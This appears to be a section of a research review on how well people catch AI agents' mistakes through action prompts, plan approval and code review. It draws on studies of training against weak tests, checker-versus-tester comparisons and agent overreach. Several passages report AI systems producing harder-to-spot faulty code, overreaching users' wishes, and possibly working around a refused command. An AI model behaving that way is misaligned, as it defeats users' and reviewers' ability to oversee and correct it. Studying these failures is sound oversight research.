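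These reviewers tested the models, but their approvals weren't used in training. For the reading questions, the researchers trained with models that predicted human preferences, one of which drew on judgements people had made without a time limit. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The experiment therefore shows that training against a superficial check can make errors harder for people to spot, but it doesn't show what training on hurried approvals would do.

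The trained models' faulty programs often passed every test that a reviewer wrote. They were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Reviewers tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the original's, and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved and people missed their remaining mistakes far less often.

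Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so nobody can tell from their results how many wrong approvals a longer review would have prevented. More time probably would have helped with the reading questions. Reviewers used the full three minutes they were given, but the passages averaged around 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace.

The same problem could arise if a company trained a coding agent on its users' approvals. Suppose the agent produces two versions of a login fix, and one breaks password resets. A reviewer with two minutes sees that both pass the existing tests and approves both. Training on those approvals would reward the broken version as much as the working one. With ten minutes, the reviewer might try a password reset and reject the broken version, so training would favour the working one.

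## Tests and usage data from agents that ask permission

Many approvals cover much less work than a login fix. The agent asks to run one command, and the person answers within seconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of how often people refuse dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one action prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

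The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic checker in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of this table can be calculated.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

With this many people, chance could move the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way.

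The testers would have added very little as a second line of defence, raising the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. They caught six of the 116 commands that the checker missed (5 percent), compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. The testers and the checker tended to miss the same commands, so the two checks weren't independent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because testers approved most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. In Turan's capacity model, a fresh reviewer stops every dangerous action and an exhausted one still stops 20 percent, which is more than these testers stopped even early in a session.

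Some of the decline may not be fatigue either, since Anthropic doesn't say it assigned the number of earlier prompts at random. Suppose half the testers refuse 29 percent of dangerous commands and the other half refuse 5 percent, however many prompts they have already answered. Together they refuse 17 percent. If the careful half work slowly and never reach 50 prompts, the rate in long sessions falls to 5 percent without anyone becoming less careful. To rule this out, researchers could have everyone answer 60 prompts and choose at random whether the dangerous one comes fifth or fifty-fifth.

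The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little at stake. Someone who expects a command to wreck only a disposable test machine may approve it knowingly, which isn't strictly a wrong approval. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic didn't vary time pressure or report how long each decision took, so the study can't show whether slower decisions would have been better.

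### How good the checker is

Anthropic published these results while announcing that the checker would become the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The post also omits how often the testers or the checker refused harmless commands during the study.

An earlier report, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, supplies part of the missing information. The version of the checker it describes blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

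Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had caught some of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to clean up a pull request doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The person who made the request has an advantage over the checker because they know what they meant. The tester study didn't test that advantage, because anyone could see that its commands were dangerous. Anthropic says the checker is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

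### Commands approved and plans rejected

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of action prompts, according to the August post. The figure was 93 percent in the earlier report. Anthropic doesn't explain the apparent increase. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have made fewer bad requests.

Users reject plans far more often, at 39 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. They may well do so, but the gap could also arise without any difference in care, because a plan contains more to disagree with. Suppose a plan has n parts and a user objects to each with a probability of 3 percent, the same as for a single command. If the objections are independent and any one of them leads to a rejection, the chance of rejecting the plan is

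$$P(\text{reject})=1-0.97^{\,n}$$

A reviewer who is no more careful with plans than with commands would reject 39 percent of plans that have about 16 parts.

A rejection can also mean different things. Someone who likes most of a plan may reject it to get a revised draft, which wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet. Refusing a command can hold up work already under way. People who ask for a plan have also shown that they want to read one. To find out whether people read plans more carefully than action prompts, researchers could put the same fault, such as deleting every shopper's saved basket, into a plan for some people and an action prompt for others. They can't find this out from Anthropic's usage data because nobody knows which of the plans and commands were bad.

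The 97 percent figure also leaves out people who have stopped seeing prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program written in a language such as Python, so they allow almost anything. Such a rule replaces many small approvals with one decision about commands the user hasn't seen yet.

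Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

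These data come from real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of flagged auto-mode sessions even if it happened as often as in manual mode.

### Why people miss rare dangers

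Psychologists have long studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for something such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share missed from 10 percent to as much as 30 or 40 percent.

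People could miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H)+z(F)\bigr)$$

For action prompts, H is the share of dangerous requests that a person refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that they refuse. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before refusing, and it is higher for someone who rarely refuses anything.

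Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large change, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true rise may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, which may mean that some studies with weaker results went unpublished, and because more than half of the qualifying comparisons lacked usable data.

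A difference in criterion, the level of suspicion at which a person refuses, could alone explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse than Hossain and colleagues' participants. With a conventional prompt, Hossain's participants refused 45 percent of unsafe requests and 8 percent of legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.26. Someone equally good at telling them apart who refused only 0.9 percent of legitimate requests would catch about 13.6 percent of the unsafe ones, the same as Anthropic's testers. The two studies used different requests, so this doesn't prove that the criterion differed. But half of Hossain's requests were unsafe, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted danger in a session. Claude Code's users refuse just 3 percent of all prompts, so they too are much less suspicious than Hossain's participants.

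Needing more evidence when danger is rare can be sensible. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes should refuse a request when what they see is more than β times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one, where

$$\beta=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a wrong rejection}}{\text{cost of a wrong approval}}$$

and p is the share of requests that are dangerous. If half are dangerous and both mistakes cost the same, β is 1. If one in 100 is dangerous, β is 99. But if a wrong approval costs 99 times as much as a wrong rejection, β is 1 again. A wrong rejection might cost a few minutes and a deleted customer database might cost months, so a reviewer who approves nearly everything because danger is rare may be giving too little weight to the harm.

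Attention also affects how often people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10 percent of the searches for some people and 50 percent for others. The researchers followed a quarter of the searches with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Clicking "absent" without really looking leads to more misses and fewer false alarms, so some of these lapses would look like a change in people's criterion for reporting a T. The researchers relied on people's own reports of their attention and couldn't control whose mind wandered.

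The effect extends beyond searching for letters on a screen. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1 percent of the emails. Filtering out most attacks automatically could therefore make people worse at catching the rest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and has proved hard to reduce.

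This suggests another explanation for the decline in Anthropic's longer sessions. A tester at the fifty-fifth prompt may be tired, but has also seen 54 prompts without a planted danger and has good reason to expect another harmless one. Anthropic's results don't separate fatigue from expectation. An experiment could separate them by showing some people an occasional dangerous command throughout the session. Those people should stay more alert than the others if expectation is the main cause, but decline like everyone else if it's fatigue.

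The effect could also reverse for action prompts because they differ from visual search. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. When one category became rarer, people began to put more borderline items into it. Reviewers of prompts also judge one item at a time and may never learn that they approved something bad, so they could become more suspicious as danger gets rarer. In the search studies, people became most reluctant to report a target when they got feedback after every answer, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Developers may get similar feedback when the commands they approve keep running without visible trouble.

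Across the search studies, short time limits had no clear effect on how far the criterion shifted. The tasks with short limits were often simpler in other ways, so this result isn't good evidence that rushing is harmless. In one earlier experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, making people wait before they could answer reduced the shift.

### Asking less often

If people are careless because they see too many prompts, showing them fewer should help. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways for an agent to ask permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's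 private messages.

One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask about | Participants wrote rules |
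|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people stricter. The group with ten spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight seconds in the group with 18, and still approved slightly more of the overreach. Overreach made up 70 percent of their prompts, compared with 39 percent for the group that saw all 18, so they should have caught more of it if the low-prevalence effect applied. The study wasn't designed to test that prediction, and people may have assumed that the model had already removed anything bad. The study took only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to build up.

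The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was about to act, and then they usually said yes. All the actions that read private data were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate, but participants couldn't know that when they set the rules. Only ten of the 35 chose "never" for reading private data, while 23 chose "ask".

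The participants had also told the researchers beforehand which actions they never wanted the agent to take. The agent asked to take 56 of those actions, and they approved 24. These approvals may have been mistakes, or the participants may have changed their minds once they saw the details. Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. For example, most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad it did.

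Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules, which weakens the comparison. The result was similar among the 94 usable participants who joined before that. Those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. The difference from the group with the model was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study also can't show why people who had written rules approved so much, since the groups differed in both when they decided and who set the rules.

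### Showing more on the approval screen

Showing people more information had a clearer effect than asking them less often. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, with 20 people using each and 960 decisions in total. The first, a conventional prompt, briefly described the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of approving.

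For the file of invoice rows, the fourth screen showed the user's restriction at the top, then statements that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind each statement. The screen included no judgment on whether the agent had broken the restriction.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time |
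|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Organised by consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding information. After statistical adjustment, organising that information by consequence was associated with a further drop of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a drop of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The consequence screen had no apparent advantage over the log when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either one.

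All four screens asked for a decision about the same single action, which suggests that a small approval unit doesn't have to hide the earlier work that makes an action dangerous. But the median decision took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the short description.

Wrong rejections also matter more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are unsafe. At the rates in the table, switching from the short description to the consequence screen would prevent about three wrong approvals, add about 58 wrong rejections and take nearly five more hours. That could be worthwhile for payments but not for routine file edits. These numbers are rough, because reviewers would probably reject fewer requests, both safe and unsafe, if only one in 100 were unsafe. The participants were unpaid volunteers working through a fixed set of scenarios, and the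 researchers suggest that later studies vary how common unsafe requests are.

### What practitioners say they do

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than these experiments suggest. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the permission questions and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim and 21 percent said they approve by default. Seventy percent said they pay close attention to permissions. Anthropic's testers were different people with less at stake, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Still, people who wrote rules in Yan's study felt as much in control as the others but blocked less, so feeling in control is a poor measure of protection.

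About 77 percent of the practitioners also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent at requests they didn't expect. This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but it won't catch a danger that isn't visible in the prompt, as with the invoice file.

The interviews suggest several reasons for approving without much thought. One participant stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and said there were too many to go through. Another often approved because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". These accounts support the idea that workload and deadlines reduce scrutiny, but they rely on memory and can't show how much workload or deadlines matter individually.

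Refusing one small action may also settle less than the reviewer expects. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. For example, a developer might refuse a command that deletes old login records. The agent should look for another way to delete them if the developer objects only to that command, but not if the developer wants to keep the records. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

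### Reports of damaged files

Public reports show what can happen when these checks fail outside an experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing file access. It classes 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that hadn't yet led to demonstrated harm.

They judged that user review had played a part in 105 of the reports. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and an approval prompt had given too little information in 31, with six reports involving both problems. One agent only needed to replace a word in a file, but its confusing prompt showed a long chain of commands and offered the option to stop asking about that editing command altogether.

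The researchers argue that constant, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. The reports fit that explanation but don't establish it, since someone may turn off prompts just to leave the agent running overnight. The 80 cases also don't show what would have happened if the users had kept reviewing. If they had refused dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would have refused about 11 of 80.

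The collection can't measure how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and most people don't publish a report when a prompt stops a bad command. It gives some idea of how much damage could be repaired after a later check. Among the incidents and attacks where the researchers could judge recovery, 31 percent were easy to recover from, 29 percent took substantial effort and 40 percent involved at least some permanent loss. A developer who drops the action prompts and relies on result approval could catch an overwritten file at the end and restore it from a backup, but couldn't take back a password the agent had already sent to someone else.

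## What records of code review show about size and speed

Result approval for code usually takes place on a pull request, and review tools record how many lines changed, who commented and how long the approval took. Researchers can use these records to study hundreds of thousands of real reviews, far more than an experiment could cover. But nobody planted faults in the code, so researchers have to judge the quality of a review from signs such as the number of problems raised or the bugs found later.

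The best-known rule based on code review records is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006.

### The Cisco study

For ten months, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, the company's audio and video conferencing software, before it was added to the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software (now SmartBear), which sells code review tools, analysed the results. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the developers used Smart Bear's product Code Collaborator. SmartBear describes the study as joint work with Cisco and uses it to promote that product.

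The full account is a chapter of the company's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. The company also published a shorter version, *largest case study code reviews ever*, on CM Crossroads.

Code Collaborator automatically recorded the length of each review and the time people spent on it. Reviewers could also log defects, but the analysts didn't consider those logs reliable. Instead, they picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions, according to the blogger Conley in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. They defined a defect as any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review, so renaming an unclear variable counted as much as closing a security hole. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but in 61 percent of reviews they found none.

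In reviews of fewer than 200 lines, reviewers often found several times the average number of defects per line. Above 200 lines the rate dropped sharply, so the company recommended a limit of 200 lines and an absolute maximum of 400. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour also found more defects per line than average, while 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average rate.

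The company also advised reviewers to stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes. According to the chapter, they became much less effective after about an hour. The one-hour limit in the article comes mainly from arithmetic, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour.

These limits are less exact than they look. The article says the data show "exactly where the boundary is", but the chapter's main advice is to review between 100 and 300 lines. The 87 percent figure also needs a baseline, because most reviews overall were below average. Reviews that found no defects made up 61 percent of the sample. The chapter says the rest ranged evenly from 10 to 130 defects per 1,000 lines, which would put about 68 percent of all reviews below the average of 32. The share was still higher for fast reviews, but the difference is much smaller than "87 percent" suggests.

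### Why defects per line is a weak measure

The company measured a review's effectiveness by defects per line. That is fair when two people read the same code, but the Cisco developers read different changes.

Suppose one pull request contains 100 lines of new login code with four faults. Another contains the same 100 lines plus 400 lines that only update the name of a function. A reviewer who finds all four faults in both finds 40 faults per 1,000 lines in the first and 8 per 1,000 in the second. The rate falls by four-fifths even though the reviewer was equally thorough, because the extra lines were easy to get right and added no faults.

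The measure also depends on two others that the chapter reports:

$$\frac{\text{defects}}{\text{lines}}=\frac{\text{defects per hour}}{\text{lines per hour}}$$

According to the chapter, reviewers found roughly the same number of defects per hour whatever the size of the review, and there was no clear link between review size and reading speed. If both were strictly true, the number of defects found per line couldn't change with size either. But the chapter also reports that a few small reviews had especially high hourly rates, which may explain part of the drop in defects found per line above 200 lines.

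The link between speed and defects is just as hard to interpret. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour finds 75 per 1,000 lines when reading 200 lines an hour, and 30 per 1,000 when reading 500. The faster reader might have found more by slowing down. But finding defects also slows people down, because they stop to write each one up, and people read difficult code more slowly.

In about 15 percent of the reviews SmartBear studied, the programmer had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change. Reviewers found very few defects in these changes, often none. The programmers might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have discouraged reviewers from thinking for themselves. SmartBear looked through 300 of these reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and raising points about other parts of the code, and concluded that the programmers had caught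 their own mistakes. Conley leaned toward the other explanation and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines with notes.

The company took a low defect rate as a sign of poor reviewing when a change was long, and as a sign of clean code when a change came with notes. Both conclusions could be right, but the rate alone doesn't support either. A low rate would also be ambiguous for coding agents, which can write a confident explanation of every change they make.

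The Cisco records don't establish that anything in particular happens at 200 or 400 lines, but the advice to keep reviews short may still be sound. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, people missed the same type of fault more often in a longer change.

### Small patches in open-source projects

Open-source projects have kept changes much smaller than the Cisco limits. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) examined six of them, including Linux and the Apache web server. Developers emailed proposed changes, called patches, to a mailing list for comment. Reviewers usually checked a patch before it joined the shared code, and the median patch reviewed this way was between 11 and 32 lines, depending on the project. The projects expected each patch to be small, complete and independent, and reviewers didn't want a bug fix mixed with new indentation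 for a large section of code.

Nobody on these projects logged defects, so the researchers counted each comment that a reviewer inserted into the quoted code as an issue. Some issues were questions or mistaken objections.

Doubling a patch from 17 lines to 34 was associated with only 12 percent more issues. On the same curve, a 170-line patch would have about 47 percent more issues than a 17-line one. Issues per line therefore fell steeply as patches got longer, as they did at Cisco.

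Some of that fall comes from how the researchers counted. They left out patches that received no reply, including any that several people had read and silently accepted, so every review in the data had at least one issue. A one-line patch that prompted a single question therefore has a rate of 1,000 issues per 1,000 lines.

The number of issues found was more strongly associated with the number of reviewers than with patch size. Having two reviewers instead of one was associated with 46 percent more issues. A second reviewer may well notice things the first one missed, but people on these mailing lists chose what to read, and a patch with obvious problems may attract more reviewers.

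Most of these projects also let trusted developers add a patch before it was reviewed. Reviewers raised fewer issues about these patches than about patches reviewed before they were added. Perhaps the trusted developers made fewer mistakes because they had more experience, or perhaps reviewers were more reluctant to object once the code was in use. On Apache and Subversion, a core developer could also post a patch, set a deadline for comments and treat silence as approval. When nobody commented, the record doesn't show whether anyone read the patch.

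### Reviews and later bugs

Researchers can count the bugs found after a release instead of relying on reviewers' comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises several such studies. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) found that low review coverage, where more changes went in without review, was associated with more defects after release. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found that a module tended to have more of these defects when more of its reviewers lacked expertise in it.

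Both results suggest that review prevents bugs, but a team that is behind schedule may write careless code and test less as well as skip reviews. Its software would then have more bugs even if the skipped reviews would have found none.

Kononenko and colleagues studied Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, and found that review quality was associated with reviewers' workload and experience, and with the number of people who took part. The link with workload could mean that reviewers with long queues spend less time on each item, or that the busiest reviewers get the hardest changes. Bosu and colleagues found that a smaller share of review comments were useful when a change touched more files, which is some evidence against spreading a change across many files, whatever its total length.

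### Size and time to merge

People also recommend small pull requests because they expect them to get through review faster. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) tested this with 826,259 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects.

The correlation between the pull requests' rank by size and their rank by time from opening to merging was only 0.26. Size therefore accounts for about 7 percent (0.26 squared) of the variation in the merge-time ranking. The relationship was similarly weak in each of ten programming languages, on every day of the week, and in another 401,790 reviews on two other platforms.

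Larger pull requests took somewhat longer to merge in every group that Kudrjavets and colleagues examined, so their conclusion that size and time to merge are unrelated is a little too strong. Rigby and colleagues likewise found that reviews lasted about 9 percent longer when a patch was twice as large. But a programmer who halves a pull request clearly shouldn't expect it to merge in half the time.

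We can learn very little from these results about how carefully anyone read the code. The median pull request had 22 lines and took about 17 hours to merge. Reading 22 lines takes a little over three minutes, even at a fairly careful 400 lines an hour. The rest of the time is spent waiting for a reviewer, running tests and making revisions. If a reviewer spent thirty seconds on the change instead of three minutes, the total would not noticeably change.

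The sample also includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out large ones that people abandoned. Three-quarters of the sampled pull requests had at most 101 lines and nine-tenths had at most 381, so SmartBear's maximum of 400 would have affected fewer than one in ten.

Developers' opinions also differ from their recorded decisions. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a survey in which Mozilla developers rated size among the most important influences on how long a review takes and what the reviewer decides. They also cite a study which found that reviewers at Mozilla and Eclipse gave excessive size as the reason for only 0.3 percent of rejections. Reviewers may prefer to ask for a smaller patch instead of rejecting the large one, or they may reject a large patch for a specific mistake, so the record mentions only the mistake.

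### Pull requests written by agents

Studies of agents' pull requests have found a clearer link between size and acceptance. Farrag reports that Destefanis and colleagues (2026) found that larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever of the agents they examined had written them. Ehsani and colleagues (2026) also found that maintainers merged larger changes less often. Ehsani's team read through rejected pull requests by hand, and the most common explanations were that reviewers had abandoned the request, that it duplicated other work, or that the software failed to build or pass its tests.

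The merge rate, like any approval rate, can't show whether people look harder at large changes from agents. Suppose agents submit 100 large pull requests, of which 40 are faulty. Careful reviewers who reject exactly those 40 have a merge rate of 60 percent. Suppose other reviewers find large pull requests tiresome, so they let 40 lapse at random and approve the other 60 unread. Their merge rate is also 60 percent, but about 24 of the 60 they approved are faulty.

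The reasons for rejection suggest that something like the second case happens. An abandoned pull request may have had no review, and an automatic test can block a broken one before a person looks at it. Hindi and colleagues (2026), also described by Farrag, found that most rejected agent pull requests closed without a comment on any line of code. A reviewer can read a change carefully and close it without commenting, but the lack of comments makes it hard to treat a rejection as evidence of a thorough check.

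Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, trained models to predict the outcome of a pull request from what was visible when it opened. Their best model was right 92.0 percent of the time, only slightly better than always guessing "merged", because maintainers merged 91.8 percent of the pull requests in the data. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, the model would rate the merged one higher about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

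The length of the title and description helped the model more than most measures of the change's size. Size was more useful for predicting how much work a review would involve, but the models still explained only 20 percent of the variation in the number of review comments and 12 percent in time to merge. Pansuriya and colleagues point out that a small change can raise a difficult design question, while a large one may be routine.

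They also found that agents' pull requests attracted slightly more discussion and took longer to merge than people's, and suggest that reviewers may be more cautious about AI-written code. But Farrag, Khelifi and colleagues (2026) found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones. Automated reviewers also comment more often on agents' work, so a longer discussion doesn't necessarily mean more human attention.

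Reviewers sometimes need to know about code that a pull request doesn't touch, which a count of changed lines leaves out. In one case, an agent edited documentation, and a reviewer recommended mentioning a different function from elsewhere in the project. Farrag found that 6.5 percent of 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests named an existing item outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method missed many such references.

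The odds of such a comment were about 35 percent higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project, and the pattern was similar for pull requests by people. A hundred changed lines may therefore take more work to review in a large project than in a small one, because the reviewer has to know more about the surrounding code. The fixed limits from the Cisco study don't account for project size.

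### What reviewers report at one large company

Few records show how a reviewer felt about a decision or whether they wanted more time. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The paper doesn't name the company they studied, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there.

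The researchers first interviewed 24 developers, choosing most of them because they reviewed a lot of code. They then sent a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code at the company. Of these, 2,590 responded in full or in part between late July and late August 2026. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. To keep the survey short, the researchers gave people different sets of questions, so each percentage in the two tables below is based on roughly 240 to 900 answers.

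| Problem in code review | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI-assisted authoring | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The pull request lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
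| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Excessive size was the most common of the 21 problems in the survey, and pressure to review faster came second. Together, these give reviewers more to check in each approval and less time to check it. Almost half the respondents said they now fell short of their own standard more often. However, descriptions of changes had become more likely to include the necessary background, probably because AI can write them in seconds.

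In the interviews, developers described where the pressure comes from. One said of colleagues who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week. A third complained that managers assume an AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and forget that somebody has to review the result. Reviewers also felt they were holding up their colleagues.

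Agents have also changed what a single approval covers. Some teams no longer discuss a design before building it, because building a version to try out has become so easy. One interviewee's team reviews the design and the code in one pull request. This combines plan approval and result approval in a single decision, so a reviewer who dislikes the design can object only after the work is done.

Seventy-one percent of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level questions such as the purpose and design of a change. For some, AI tools had made this possible by fixing small mistakes first. Others had run out of time to read every line. Fifty-six percent said that reviewing code was more tiring than it used to be, while 24 percent disagreed.

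Most respondents were already using AI to help them review. Of these, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Even so, people who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues think a heavy workload may drive people to the tools. Among those with experience of AI reviews, 46 percent worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI without checking enough themselves.

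The survey also listed 14 strategies and asked people which they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. These are some of the strategies.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's intentions and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
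| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require a pull request to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
| Block pull requests above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The most popular strategies give the author more of the work. An author who has to check an agent's code before submitting it may notice that the code keeps shoppers logged in for a month, and may be able to explain why.

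Few people had any experience of size limits, which may be why the limits look unpopular in this table. Assuming people chose only from strategies they had used or seen, about six in ten of those who knew size limits ranked them among the two most helpful. The figure was about two-thirds for authors checking their own work and around a third for extra reviewers or hours. These comparisons are rough because people who had seen only a few strategies had fewer to choose from.

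On a separate question about how reviewers had changed the way they divide their attention, the two highest-ranked answers were concentrating on selected parts of a pull request and spending more time reviewing. The results don't show which of the two ranks higher, but more people had concentrated on selected parts (57 percent) than had spent more time (34 percent). The queue model by Bartolucci and Vivo would predict this when work piles up, although the parts a reviewer skips may contain faults.

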